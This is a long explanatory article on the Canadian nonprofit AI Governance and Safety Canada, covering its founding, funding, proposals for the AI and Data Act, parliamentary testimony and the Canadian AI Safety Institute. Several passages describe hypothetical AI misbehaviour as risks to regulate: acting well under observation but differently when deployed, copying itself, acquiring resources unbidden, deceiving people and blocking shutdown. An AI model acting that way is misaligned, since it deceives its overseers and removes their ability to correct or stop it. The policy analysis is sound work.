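# AI Governance and Safety Canada and its advocacy in Ottawa

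## How AIGS Canada began and how it is organised, 2021–2023

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada, or GSIA Canada in French) is a small nonpartisan nonprofit with an office in Ottawa. It urges Canada's Parliament and federal government to prepare for advanced AI, especially for the possibility that systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a former climate campaigner, founded and leads the group. He moved to Ottawa in 2021, spent the next two years bringing together Canadians who shared this concern, and incorporated the group in 2023.

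Tessari L'Allié said in *AIGS Unveils "Governing AI - A Plan for Canada"* (2023) that the work began by asking what people could do "in Canada, and from Canada" to make AI turn out well. Canadians can pass laws, fund research and educate the public at home. But companies elsewhere, mostly in the United States and China, build the most powerful systems, so a Canadian group worried about those systems also needs its government to influence other governments.

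### The risks in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, and AIGS Canada uses the term for the first AI systems that match or outcompete people in the real world. It uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or shut down a system that is causing harm. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a national or global scale, with human extinction as the extreme case.

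In *New to the idea of advanced AI risk*, AIGS Canada's introduction for beginners, contributor Anson Ho divides the dangers by cause. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with a capable system. Ho's example is a group of scientists who, as a demonstration, had an AI system design chemical weapons with a higher predicted toxicity than any known weapon. Misalignment is a system's failure to do what its designers want. A system might behave well while closely watched in training but differently in the world, which is one way people could lose control of it. Structural risk comes from the conditions in which companies and states build AI. Rivals in a race have reason to cut corners on safety, and rapid adoption can widen inequality faster than institutions adjust.

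Ho bases part of the case for urgency on a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, 48% of whom saw a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey measures how worried researchers were and is only weak evidence of how likely the outcome is. In the same introduction, Ho argues that AI ethics (fairness, privacy, accountability) complements AI safety because progress in either field helps the other.

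### From climate politics to AI

Before working on AI, Tessari L'Allié worked on climate change. FWD50, a conference on digital government, introduced him as a former engineer, filmmaker and climate advocate. He ran for office three times for the Greens and lost each time. According to the Elections Database's page *Wyatt Tessari*, he won 1.5% of the vote in a Quebec riding in the 2011 federal election, 8.7% in Burnaby-Edmonds in British Columbia's 2013 election, and 2.8% in Burnaby South in the 2015 federal election.

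In 2015, Tessari L'Allié began reading books that convinced him that AI risk, rather than climate change, was the defining issue for his generation, according to *Doom, Inc*, a long article on the AI safety movement for the Canadian business news site The Logic (Brownell, 2023). One was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a superintelligent AI would be friendly. Tessari L'Allié spent the following years on research, started an earlier nonprofit to promote discussion of how to build a good future, and wrote a book about the century's trends, *A Path Forward This Century*.

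Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's work turned to advocacy with the move to Ottawa in 2021. In 2022 he received funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to direct their donations and careers to wherever they will do the most good. The fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists US$87,000 for him in May 2022 to "connect, expand and enable the AGI safety community in Canada". Soon afterwards he introduced himself on the movement's online forum as the new "field-builder" for Canada, someone whose job is to recruit and connect people in a young field. He already had a Slack server (a shared workspace for group chat), an events calendar and some proposed projects, and the first monthly newsletter was due that week.

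The nonprofit came last and was announced on 1 April 2023 in *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit To Advance AI Governance* (Tessari L'Allié and Gibney, 2023), which described it as a cross-partisan network of people from universities, industry, the public service and civil society. Mario Gibney, the co-founder and first director of partnerships, said the founders had learned from working in the tech industry how few resources went to AI safety. In the first year, they planned to enlarge the community, lobby government and build a national network of leaders.

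Three days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *AIGS Canada's statement on FLI's Pause Giant AI Experiments Open Letter*, Tessari L'Allié strongly supported the letter as a step in the debate but doubted that a pause alone would be enough. At the end of May, a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who built much of their careers in Canada.

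*AIGS Canada Supports the Centre for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk*, by Tessari L'Allié and Gibney, endorsed the statement on 8 June as "both factually correct and an important step". "Factually correct" does not suit a ranking of priorities, but the endorsement made the new group's position clear. The group was more guarded on policy. In October Tessari L'Allié spoke at a rally on Parliament Hill, one of several held around the world that day to demand a ban on superintelligent AI. About 20 people came. He told Brownell that he shared the concerns of people who wanted a pause, but that AIGS Canada was not calling for one.

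### Federal AI policy when AIGS Canada arrived

Ottawa had paid for AI research for years before it tried to regulate AI. Casovan, Piovesan and Pascu, in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, trace the spending to 2017, when the federal government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy with C$125 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) led the work with three research institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. An advisory council on AI followed in 2019. The Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) puts federal funding announced for AI and digital research infrastructure since 2016 at more than C$4.4 billion, over half of it in the 2024 budget.

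Efforts to regulate AI began in June 2022 with Bill C-27, which combined a reform of privacy law with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Act would have placed duties on the people who build or operate "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, sponsored the bill. While MPs considered it, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023. The AI Governance Tracker describes the code as an interim measure with six aims: safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, reliable performance and accountability. Signatories included Cohere, IBM and Mastercard. When AIGS Canada started work, the country had a good deal of public money for AI but no federal statute written to govern it.

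A parliamentary committee is the most open route into lawmaking for a small organisation. After the House of Commons approves a bill in principle, at second reading, it normally sends the bill to a standing committee, a permanent group of MPs from several parties. Members of the public can send the committee a written brief, which often proposes exact changes of wording. The committee also invites witnesses, who make a short opening statement and then answer questions from MPs of each party in turn. Finally, the MPs go through the bill clause by clause, vote on amendments and report it back to the House.

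Bill C-27 went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the Industry committee). AIGS Canada submitted its brief there in November 2023, and Tessari L'Allié testified in January 2024. Committees can also study a subject without a bill before them. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), an official transcript, the chair of the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (the Ethics committee) resumed a study of AI and its regulation in January 2026 and introduced Tessari L'Allié as the witness for the first hour. A brief or testimony puts an argument on the public record and in front of the members who vote, but does not oblige them to act.

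### The network and the policy course

AIGS Canada's work is half lobbying and half what it calls movement-building. It argues that Canada will not act effectively on AI, or keep acting, without strong networks, a coordinated AI sector and educated, engaged citizens. The way Canada makes rules lends this some support. *Unit 3* of AIGS Canada's policy course teaches that Parliament settles only part of what an AI law does, because officials write much of the detail afterwards in regulations, and technical standards fill in more. The AI and Data Act relied on federal power over interprovincial and international trade, while health care, education and labour standards fall under provincial jurisdiction. Sympathetic civil servants, lawyers and researchers across the country might be able to follow all of this, which is too much for a handful of people in Ottawa.

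AIGS Canada's members talk on Slack, receive a newsletter and attend events. The website offers career guidance and a list of other AI organisations, and a volunteer manager looks after people who want to help. Some of the events are run by other groups that invite the founder, Tessari L'Allié, to speak. While Parliament was debating the AI and Data Act, two effective altruism groups put him on a panel called *Governing High Impact AI Systems* with researchers on ethical standards and the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. At a later event, *AI Governance and Safety*, he explained the national AI strategy under a new government to an audience at an arts and technology society.

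The most developed piece of this work, a course on Canadian AI policy, came after the founding years. AIGS Canada taught it to a selected group in the summer of 2025 and then turned it into a self-paced course for members. It is meant for people who are early in a policy career or new to AI policy and have already taken an introductory course in AI governance from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. According to AIGS Canada's *Canadian AI Policy Course*, the organisers of the taught version looked for applicants with the strongest potential to do original policy work afterwards and did not require policy experience.

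The syllabus has six units:

- the challenges of governing AI, and why middle powers such as Canada matter;
- insider and outsider strategies for shaping policy;
- the Canadian AI ecosystem and its main players;
- the links between AI policy and technical methods of governing AI;
- Canadian measures before 2025, current efforts and what may come next;
- proposals for Canada, and next steps for the participant.

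In the unit on the ecosystem, participants learn how a bill becomes law and how to search Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, for what individual MPs have said about AI. They then pick one organisation or official from a map of the field, argue why that player is well placed to shape policy, and describe their doubts about being able to influence it.

Members who want to study together can form their own class. AIGS Canada's *How to take this course* includes templates for 90-minute online sessions with 4 to 16 people, who can take turns as facilitator. The course offers no certificate. Former participants include a manager of the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (the federal body for AI safety research), a scientific adviser in Quebec's public health institute, a government relations professional and a law student. The theory of change calls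 for people like these, but no public evidence shows that the course led any of them to their posts. AIGS Canada has not published the size of the 2025 group. It last updated the material in October 2025. It says it lacks the capacity to keep the course current and is looking for a volunteer to take it over (AIGS Canada, 2025).

### Staff, boards and money

In November 2025 the team had seven members, spread from Victoria to Moncton. They were Tessari L'Allié; Kathrin Gardhouse, a lawyer with a doctorate in philosophy who leads on policy; a research analyst; and people responsible for events, outreach, volunteers and technology. AIGS Canada does not state which of them it pays, or for how many hours. Gardhouse and the research analyst also held positions at other AI policy organisations.

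The founders added outside expertise in the autumn of 2023, just before the group's first white paper and its brief on the AI and Data Act. In October AIGS Canada announced a board of advisors to comment on policy, advise on strategy and raise the group's profile. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, joined it with Gibney and Darren McKee, a policy adviser and podcast host. In December the board of directors, which is legally responsible for the organisation, grew from three members to seven. The five new directors AIGS Canada introduced came from social work, knowledge management, product management, bank data governance and telecommunications law. They brought experience of running organisations, while AI expertise stayed mostly with the advisors. Two years later Tessari L'Allié and Gardhouse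 held two of the seven directors' seats, so staff were a minority on the board that supervised them.

Outsiders have pressed AIGS Canada hardest about its funding. The organisation says it is funded by individual Canadian donors, and Tessari L'Allié told Brownell in 2023 that these were small and medium-sized donors and that it took no foreign funding. Brownell also reported the founder's own grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the US$87,000 of 2022 and a further US$17,000, which helped start AIGS Canada. Brownell dates both to 2022, but Bergal and colleagues date the smaller one, a three-month stipend, to February 2023. Their report also lists US$50,000 given to McKee in August 2022 to write a book about the threat of AGI, more than a year before McKee became an advisor. About 45% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker.

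Tessari L'Allié answered that the grants went to an individual, not to AIGS Canada. That is accurate, since the fund decided on both grants before the April 2023 launch, and it is consistent with the claim about Canadian donors. Even so, foreign money from the effective altruism movement supported the founder while he was building the network that the nonprofit took over.

Brownell argued more broadly that public alarm about AI came from a coordinated, well-funded campaign. The article quoted Richard Sutton, another Canadian AI pioneer, who had read the movement's main writers and found people "using all the levers to generate fear" instead of making an argument. AIGS Canada replied the next day, in *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."*, that the article had skipped the technical reasons for concern, that spending on making AI more capable was a hundred times the spending on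 making it safe, and that effective altruism "does not control or represent AIGS". The reply is right that a funder's motives do not show whether a risk is real, but it did not mention the two grants.

AIGS Canada does not publish its budget, the names or number of its donors, or how many members, Slack users or newsletter subscribers it has. Its standing under federal lobbying law is also unclear. The founders announced in 2023 that they would lobby government, but AIGS Canada's pages about its staff, funding and activities do not mention any registration. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada requires registered lobbyists to report monthly on the conversations they arrange with ministers, MPs and senior officials. Being unregistered would not in itself break the law, which covers an organisation only when lobbying takes up a significant part of its paid employees' work. The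 law also exempts briefs and testimony to parliamentary committees, which is how AIGS Canada has made its best-documented arguments.

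## The attempt to rewrite the AI and Data Act, 2023–2025

AIGS Canada sent the Industry committee two briefs on the AI and Data Act. It proposed rewriting most of the Act in the first, dated 3 November 2023, and asked for five changes in the second, four months later. By then the industry minister had published amendments and Tessari L'Allié had testified.

In the covering letter to AIGS Canada's first brief, Tessari L'Allié (2023) told the committee's chair that the group would set out what protecting Canadians required, then work with MPs on the compromises it expected to make. He added that, with unlimited time, it would recommend separating the Act from Bill C-27 and reintroducing it after long consultation. Many of the Act's critics wanted exactly that, so much of their disagreement with AIGS Canada was over whether there was time to do it.

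### Four tiers of risk

AIGS Canada wanted the Act itself to include baseline definitions of "high-impact" rather than leave the term to later regulations. Regulators could add to these definitions but not make them meaningless. It also wanted the law to concentrate on general-purpose systems. Canada already had statutes on banking, motor vehicles and human rights, and the departments responsible for them could handle most AI built for a single job, but none could handle a chatbot that people use in every sector.

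| Tier | AIGS Canada's examples | Treatment under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable-risk systems | A system able to design weapons of mass destruction | A ban until the regulator accepts proof of safety |
| High-risk general-purpose systems | Chatbots able to write malware, push users to suicide or eliminate millions of jobs | Licences, audits, incident reports, safety and security standards, public consultation before release |
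| High-risk single-purpose systems | Algorithms for decisions about jobs or justice | The bill's existing duties for high-impact systems, mainly where no sector law applies |
| Moderate- and low-risk systems | Netflix recommendations | Exemption by default |

Much of this was mild. AIGS Canada expected the exemption to cover the great majority of AI systems in Canada, and for single-purpose systems it largely kept the government's own duties. The radical part was the ban. AIGS Canada listed seven capabilities that would make a system an unacceptable risk:

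- designing weapons of mass destruction, or otherwise providing the means to make them;
- directing lethal weapons autonomously, outside the control of the Minister of National Defence;
- modifying itself unprompted, or enabling other systems to improve themselves recursively;
- copying itself to computers outside its owner's control;
- acquiring money, computing power or other resources without instruction;
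- actively deceiving people;
- avoiding or blocking attempts to shut it down.

Most items on the list are ways people could lose control of a system, and AIGS Canada returned to the list in testimony in 2026. The list would have been hard to apply. For example, AIGS Canada classed a system as actively deceptive if it could lie to people or manipulate them into harmful acts in pursuit of a goal. A system that only gave users false information by mistake was passively deceptive and belonged in the licensed tier. A prosecutor would have needed a reliable way to tell the two apart, and AIGS Canada proposed no test.

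### Counting operations

AIGS Canada also defined unacceptable risk by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough guide to the model's capability. It set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which it took to be slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and argued that nobody could reliably predict what larger systems would be able to do. For the same reason, it objected to the 10²⁶ threshold that the White House had chosen four days earlier for regulating large models. It proposed classing general-purpose systems as high-risk if their training used at least 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-3.5, or if they reached a score that regulators would set on a recognised test.

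The count included all the training a model had ever received. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above 10²⁴ and so requires a licence. If that company or another developer later trains the model with 5 × 10²⁴ more, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The model is now an unacceptable-risk system, although neither round of training reaches 10²⁵ alone. AIGS Canada reasoned that further training keeps a model's existing capabilities and adds to them. Without the rule, a developer could also have avoided the ban by training a model in stages.

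The official French version of the brief has no "and" or "or" between the capability test and the size test, so the wording leaves unclear whether a system had to meet both or just one. The reasoning only works if one was enough. AIGS Canada wanted the size limit because nobody could know a large model's capabilities in advance, and a limit that applied only after someone had demonstrated a dangerous capability would not address that problem. If both tests were required, the ban would also not have covered a small model that could design a biological weapon.

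On that reading, the law would have banned every frontier model of 2026 until the regulator cleared it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and developers have trained much larger models since, so the frontier models of 2026 would almost certainly all be above 10²⁵ operations. AIGS Canada also expected regulators to lower the limit as training methods improved, because a given capability would then take fewer operations. The ban covered possession and attempted possession, but most Canadians use frontier models over the internet without holding a copy, and AIGS Canada did not say whether that would count as possession. A Canadian laboratory that trained such a model, or a university that downloaded one, would clearly have broken the law.

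### Prison, licences and a commission

The bill's criminal offence applied to people who knowingly made a dangerous system available and caused harm. AIGS Canada thought this encouraged companies to develop such systems in private, so it wanted to make possession itself a crime. It argued that only the threat of prison would deter companies with billions of dollars at stake, but did not propose sentence lengths. Under its proposal, the regulator could lift the moratorium for a system once its safety and public benefit were certain beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. AIGS Canada considered the behaviour of these systems unpredictable, and it did not explain how a developer could gather the proof without first building the system.

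For high-risk general-purpose systems, the duties would begin before training and continue through release and operation. Developers would apply for a licence through an online form, assess the system's likely effects, report incidents as airlines do, and consult the public before release. Auditors would have to try hard to make the system fail instead of working through a checklist. Developers would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them has the model. Makers and owners of AI hardware would have to report their capacity and know who their customers are. Publishing the weights of a high-risk model in breach of the licensing rules would be a crime, putting much open-source development at legal risk.

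AIGS Canada also argued that the bill covered too little. The bill applied to complete AI systems but not to models on their own, which Tessari L'Allié compared to a law on computers that exempts any computer without a screen and keyboard. Because the bill relied on the federal power over trade, it also did not cover non-commercial open-source models or political parties. AIGS Canada warned that a party could soon automate millions of persuasive phone calls without voters realising they were talking to a machine. It also wanted to remove the exemptions for government and national security. It argued that Parliament could widen the bill's scope without relying on the trade power, because advanced AI was a new problem that the provinces could not handle separately.

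A Canadian AI safety and ethics commission, modelled on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, would have run all this, with at least 50 staff and the power to make regulations and issue orders. It would have been only partly independent, because AIGS Canada proposed putting it in the industry department, whose job is to promote innovation. AIGS Canada acknowledged the conflict of interest but saw no better place for the commission, and hoped that independent appointments and seats for other departments would limit the problem.

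### The minister's amendments

AIGS Canada held back its exact legal wording until it had seen the government's amendments, which came on 28 November in a package from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The minister, Champagne, now defined a high-impact system by its intended use and listed seven classes: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. The list would be in a schedule to the Act, which cabinet could change without a new bill.

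Companies would have separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, a company would have to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, make its best efforts to let people identify AI-generated output, and have a third party check its compliance. An AI and Data Commissioner within the industry department could audit companies and test their systems. But the duties would apply only to systems and models made available or used in interprovincial or international trade. Companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, when AIGS Canada expected some of the worst dangers to appear.

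### The hearing of 29 January 2024

Tessari L'Allié used his opening statement to argue that AI would eventually outperform people at everything, and left out the details of the brief. He said such systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction, escape human control and make much human labour less useful. He told MPs that many leading experts expected human-level AI in two to five years, and that engineers at the leading laboratories gave it a 5% to 10% chance of arriving in 2024. He called the minister's amendments a good step.

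According to the House of Commons transcript, MPs mostly asked how seriously to take the risks of AI and who should be in charge. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked how MPs could weigh one witness who called AI just mathematics against another who thought it could end humanity in two to five years. Tessari L'Allié had given that range for human-level AI, not for extinction, but he didn't correct Perkins and answered that the money, data and computing power going into AI were all growing exponentially. When Perkins asked about rivals such as China and Russia, Tessari L'Allié replied that China was ahead of Canada in regulating AI, because governments that depend on control fear losing it.

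Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois said that people had feared for their jobs in earlier technological revolutions and had adapted over 30 or 40 years. Tessari L'Allié answered that people had always been able to do something the machines could not, and that this might stop being true. Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how to manage the change. He admitted that nobody knew, and said that a law could slow some capabilities while the country worked it out. Brad Vis, a Conservative, doubted that one department could both promote and police AI. Tessari L'Allié suggested keeping the regulator in the industry department and adding a parliamentary office to oversee it.

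No MP asked him about the size limits or the ban on possession. The sharpest criticism of such limits came from another witness, Todd Bailey of Scale AI, a federally backed organisation that funds AI projects in industry. Bailey predicted that developers would keep their models just below any limit, as liquor stores crowd the border of a dry county, and argued that smaller models could do as much harm as large ones. AIGS Canada had foreseen the first effect and welcomed it, since smaller training runs use less energy. Its list of capabilities, which applied to models of any size, addressed the second point. That is a fair answer, but it means the scheme relies mostly on the list, which had no tests.

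Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, agreed with Tessari L'Allié that large models could pose catastrophic risks and wanted Parliament to pass the Act quickly. She preferred a confidential register of the largest models, whose developers would tell the government what they had built and what it could do. She was wary of an independent commission charged only with preventing harm, because it might give too little weight to AI's benefits.

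### Five remaining changes

AIGS Canada responded to the committee on 1 March in *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations for the AI & Data Act* (Tessari L'Allié, 2024). The group liked most of the package. It called the adjustable schedule "a very elegant solution", better than its own four fixed tiers. It also supported the separate duties for general-purpose systems, the Commissioner's audit powers, orders to stop operating a system, and the rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine.

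It opposed defining high-impact systems by use alone and limiting the Act to trade. It also objected that cabinet would approve every important regulation and that nobody independent would oversee the minister or the Commissioner. From these complaints it drew up five requests:

1. Add capabilities, such as active deception and unprompted self-modification, to the definition and schedule of high-impact systems.
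2. Remove the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open source, and ban the worst offences outright.
3. Let the Commissioner make regulations, under the eye of a parliamentary office or a separate minister for AI.
4. Use a schedule to list which businesses in the AI supply chain the Act covers, so that regulators can add others, such as hardware makers.
5. Make the most senior person in an organisation legally liable by default, as Quebec's privacy law does.

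AIGS Canada had dropped the size limits, the moratorium on possession and the demand for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It no longer insisted on writing licences into the Act, because regulators could add them later under the minister's text. It still preferred a commission but would accept a stronger Commissioner. It continued to argue that some capabilities are dangerous whatever a system is for, and that the law should apply in the laboratory. The November brief would have banned systems with such capabilities, whereas adding the capabilities to the high-impact list would have regulated them.

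### The case for starting again

On the same day, the committee received a very different package from a coalition of civil liberties groups, academics and the businessman Jim Balsillie. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) called the Act "fundamentally broken" and compared it to an aircraft unfit to fly. The coalition wanted MPs to remove the Act from Bill C-27 and redraft it after public consultation, because the government had consulted hardly anyone outside the AI industry before introducing it. The coalition attached amendments only in case the committee went ahead with the Act.

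The most serious complaint came from the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada. In a submission quoted by Balsillie and colleagues, the Assembly objected that there had been "no Nation-to-Nation consultation between Canada and First Nations", and linked First Nations' control over their data to their right to govern themselves. AIGS Canada listed First Nations among the partners its commission would work with, but this did not meet the objection because it would have involved them only in administering the law, not in deciding its contents.

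The two camps agreed on more of the law's content than their conclusions suggest. The coalition also wanted to end the security exemptions, make the Commissioner independent and stop defining high-impact systems by intended use alone. It wanted to ban unacceptable risks too, but its main example was a use, facial recognition in public places, rather than a capability. Its chief concern was human rights. Christelle Tessono, one of the signatories, had already said in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* that the Act did not address algorithms' effects on those rights. Other critics in the article wanted the Act to cover harm to groups as well as individuals.

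Business critics worried instead about vague or broad rules. Bailey told the committee that such rules would drive Canadian AI companies abroad, and that a class such as "health care" could cover software for scheduling operating rooms. He accepted that government should regulate AI but wanted to split off the Act for proper study, and complained that AI businesses had made up only 5% of the witnesses. But Nicole Janssen, who runs the AI company AltaML, called the bill necessary at the same hearing. Sookman (2024), writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, wanted Canada to wait and follow larger trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

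AIGS Canada told all of them that Canadians could not wait for another bill, because laboratories were racing to build AI smarter than people and existing systems were already causing harm. Champagne similarly warned that delay would leave AI unregulated for many more years.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because passing the Act would not have brought quick protection. The bill left much of its detail to regulations that the government never published, and the government did not expect the Act to come into force before 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). Hadfield expected the regulations to take at least two years. A new bill would have needed regulations too, so starting again would still have been slower.

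AIGS Canada itself wrote in November that the Act's existing duties for high-impact systems could not protect anyone from the risks of AGI. The minister's amendments helped, since they let cabinet add new duties for general-purpose systems by regulation. But cabinet could add only uses, not capabilities, to the high-impact schedule, and research stayed outside the Act. Urgency was a good reason to pass the Act with AIGS Canada's changes but a much weaker reason to pass it without them, at least for someone whose main fear was loss of control.

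### How the bill ended

Canada neither passed Bill C-27 nor started over with a new bill. The committee began to go through the bill clause by clause but paused on 29 May 2024, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker. It met once more on the bill in September, and in November it confirmed that the pause would last until at least February 2025. On 6 January 2025, fourteen months after AIGS Canada wrote that there was no time for long consultations, prorogation ended the parliamentary session and the bill with it. Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) explains that a government that wants to revive such a bill must introduce it again, unless the House agrees to restore it to its earlier stage.

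The committee never sent an amended bill back to the House, so none of AIGS Canada's requests reached a final vote or became law. Some had counterparts in the minister's proposed text, including separate duties for general-purpose systems, categories that regulators could update, and some coverage of models on their own. AIGS Canada cannot clearly be credited with these, because Champagne had told the committee in September and early October 2023, a month before the first brief, that he was considering changes on high-impact and general-purpose systems, and the November package credits "stakeholders" without naming them. The coverage of models was the closest match, but it applied only to models that developers supplied commercially for use in high-impact systems. The five changes proposed in March 2024 came after the minister's text, and the government published no later version that included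 them.

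## The first white papers and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2023–2026

AIGS Canada wanted five things from Ottawa, one of which was the AI and Data Act. It set out all five in a white paper, *Governing AI: A Plan for Canada*, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before its first brief on the Act. The paper gave the government until the end of June 2024 to act. An updated edition, *Governing AI* (2024), revised the five requests on 26 June 2024 and gave the government another year.

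### Two plans for Ottawa

The white papers cover AI ranging from single-purpose systems to possible AGI. Tessari L'Allié explained the danger of AGI when he presented the plan to the Industry committee in January 2024, in a statement AIGS Canada published as *"Canada's on us"*. He argued that a system smarter than people could by definition outcompete them, so nobody could stop it if it began to treat people as a threat.

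A system that can outcompete people is not necessarily hostile, so the argument about control needs more than a definition. Tessari L'Allié also relied on research suggesting that sufficiently intelligent systems may behave adversarially by default, but he did not tell MPs which research he meant.

The table gives the recommendations in both editions, with their rank in each.

| Subject | October 2023 | June 2024 |
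|---|---|---|
| Government machinery | 1st: a central AI agency in the Privy Council Office | 1st: a Ministry of AI |
| Research | 2nd: more than C$500 million for safety and governance | 4th: the same sum, coordinated by the new safety institute, plus a share of public computing power |
| International work | 3rd: fund global efforts and lead talks on new institutions | 2nd: host talks during Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 |
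| AI and Data Act | 4th: improve and pass it, with a commission for high-risk models | 3rd: improve and pass it, and move its Commissioner to the new ministry |
| National conversation | 5th: nationwide public consultations | 5th: the same |

AIGS Canada wanted a team of experts in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The team would follow AI, brief the country's leaders, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal departments. AIGS Canada argued that the industry department had neither the mandate nor the incentive to weigh everything at stake.

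The ministry proposed in 2024 would do the same work, but it would also be represented in cabinet and regulate AI. AIGS Canada would then no longer need the compromise in its 2023 brief, which was to put the regulator inside the industry department.

The C$500 million for research was almost as much as the C$568.8 million Ottawa had committed to the whole Pan-Canadian AI Strategy by 2024. AIGS Canada justified the amount by citing the hundreds of billions that companies were spending each year to make AI more capable. C$500 million is well under 1% of that spending.

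In its 2023 paper, AIGS Canada offered three models for international work: CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science; and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It recommended leading a conversation about them without choosing one. In both editions, AIGS Canada warned that domestic regulation without global coordination would push AI development to other countries. Business critics of the AI and Data Act used much the same argument to urge caution, while AIGS Canada used it to argue for pursuing a law and an international agreement together.

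The national conversation was to cover jobs, the concentration of wealth, and the balance between AI's rewards and risks. Tessari L'Allié withdrew part of this proposal in March 2026, when he told the Industry committee that the government should still consult the public about jobs, but that on safety it had to "act first to protect the public and explain later" because there was no time for consultation.

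### What AIGS Canada asked of a safety institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of AI and usually tests models. One first appeared in AIGS Canada's plan in June 2024, more than two months after the government had promised to create one. AIGS Canada had not asked for an institute in its five recommendations of 2023 or its January 2024 testimony.

AIGS Canada wanted to widen the planned institute's role so that it would coordinate the C$500 million of research, on policy as well as technical safety. It also wanted a bigger budget for the institute, calling the C$50 million the government had promised insufficient. Power over companies would belong to the commission AIGS Canada had proposed in 2023 or, under the 2024 plan, to the AI and Data Commissioner, rather than to the institute.

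### The institute Ottawa built

The United Kingdom and the United States announced safety institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On the summit's second day, a journalist asked Champagne whether Canada would follow. "We're looking into that," he said, in an interview published as *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2023). He liked the testing that the British and Americans planned, but thought countries would probably have to coordinate any licensing of models. Bengio quickly backed the idea of a Canadian institute.

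Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the institute's funding on 7 April 2024, as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that C$2 billion was for computing power and C$50 million, about 2% of the package, was for the institute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced creation of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute's funding covers five years, an average of C$10 million a year.

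Champagne launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. It is part of the industry department, and two other bodies carry out its research. CIFAR received C$27 million to fund projects across the country and help the institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire scientists to work on safety. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, took on cybersecurity and international AI safety. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, expected some of the council's work to be classified.

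The institute's research covers synthetic content, such as deepfakes, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The second subject is close to what AIGS Canada means by loss of control. But the government put disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference first in its announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Elissa Strome, who leads the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told The Logic that bias and disinformation needed urgent work but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

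The institute can fund research and test models, but it cannot license a model, require a developer to hand one over, or stop a release. When it opened, the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for access before release, according to Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). Eight leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute check their models before launch, but the institute then had trouble getting access.

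In early 2025 the government added a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Bengio, to advise the minister and the institute on risks and research priorities. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists ten members, mostly professors of computer science, and none from AIGS Canada's staff or boards. At least one member, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, shares AIGS Canada's main fear, loss of control. Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic testing whether its AI could pursue hidden aims. Speaking in a personal capacity, he told the Industry committee in March 2026 that he agreed with Tessari L'Allié about loss of control.

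The group's independence is limited. The minister appoints its members, and the industry department acts as its secretariat. The group can warn the government in private, but the department must approve any report before the group publishes it.

### Money and output to 2026

Much of the institute's visible work has been funding research. CIFAR launched two research networks in November 2025, one on AI-generated evidence in the legal system and one on inequality between languages. In February 2026 it committed C$1 million to a global AI safety initiative.

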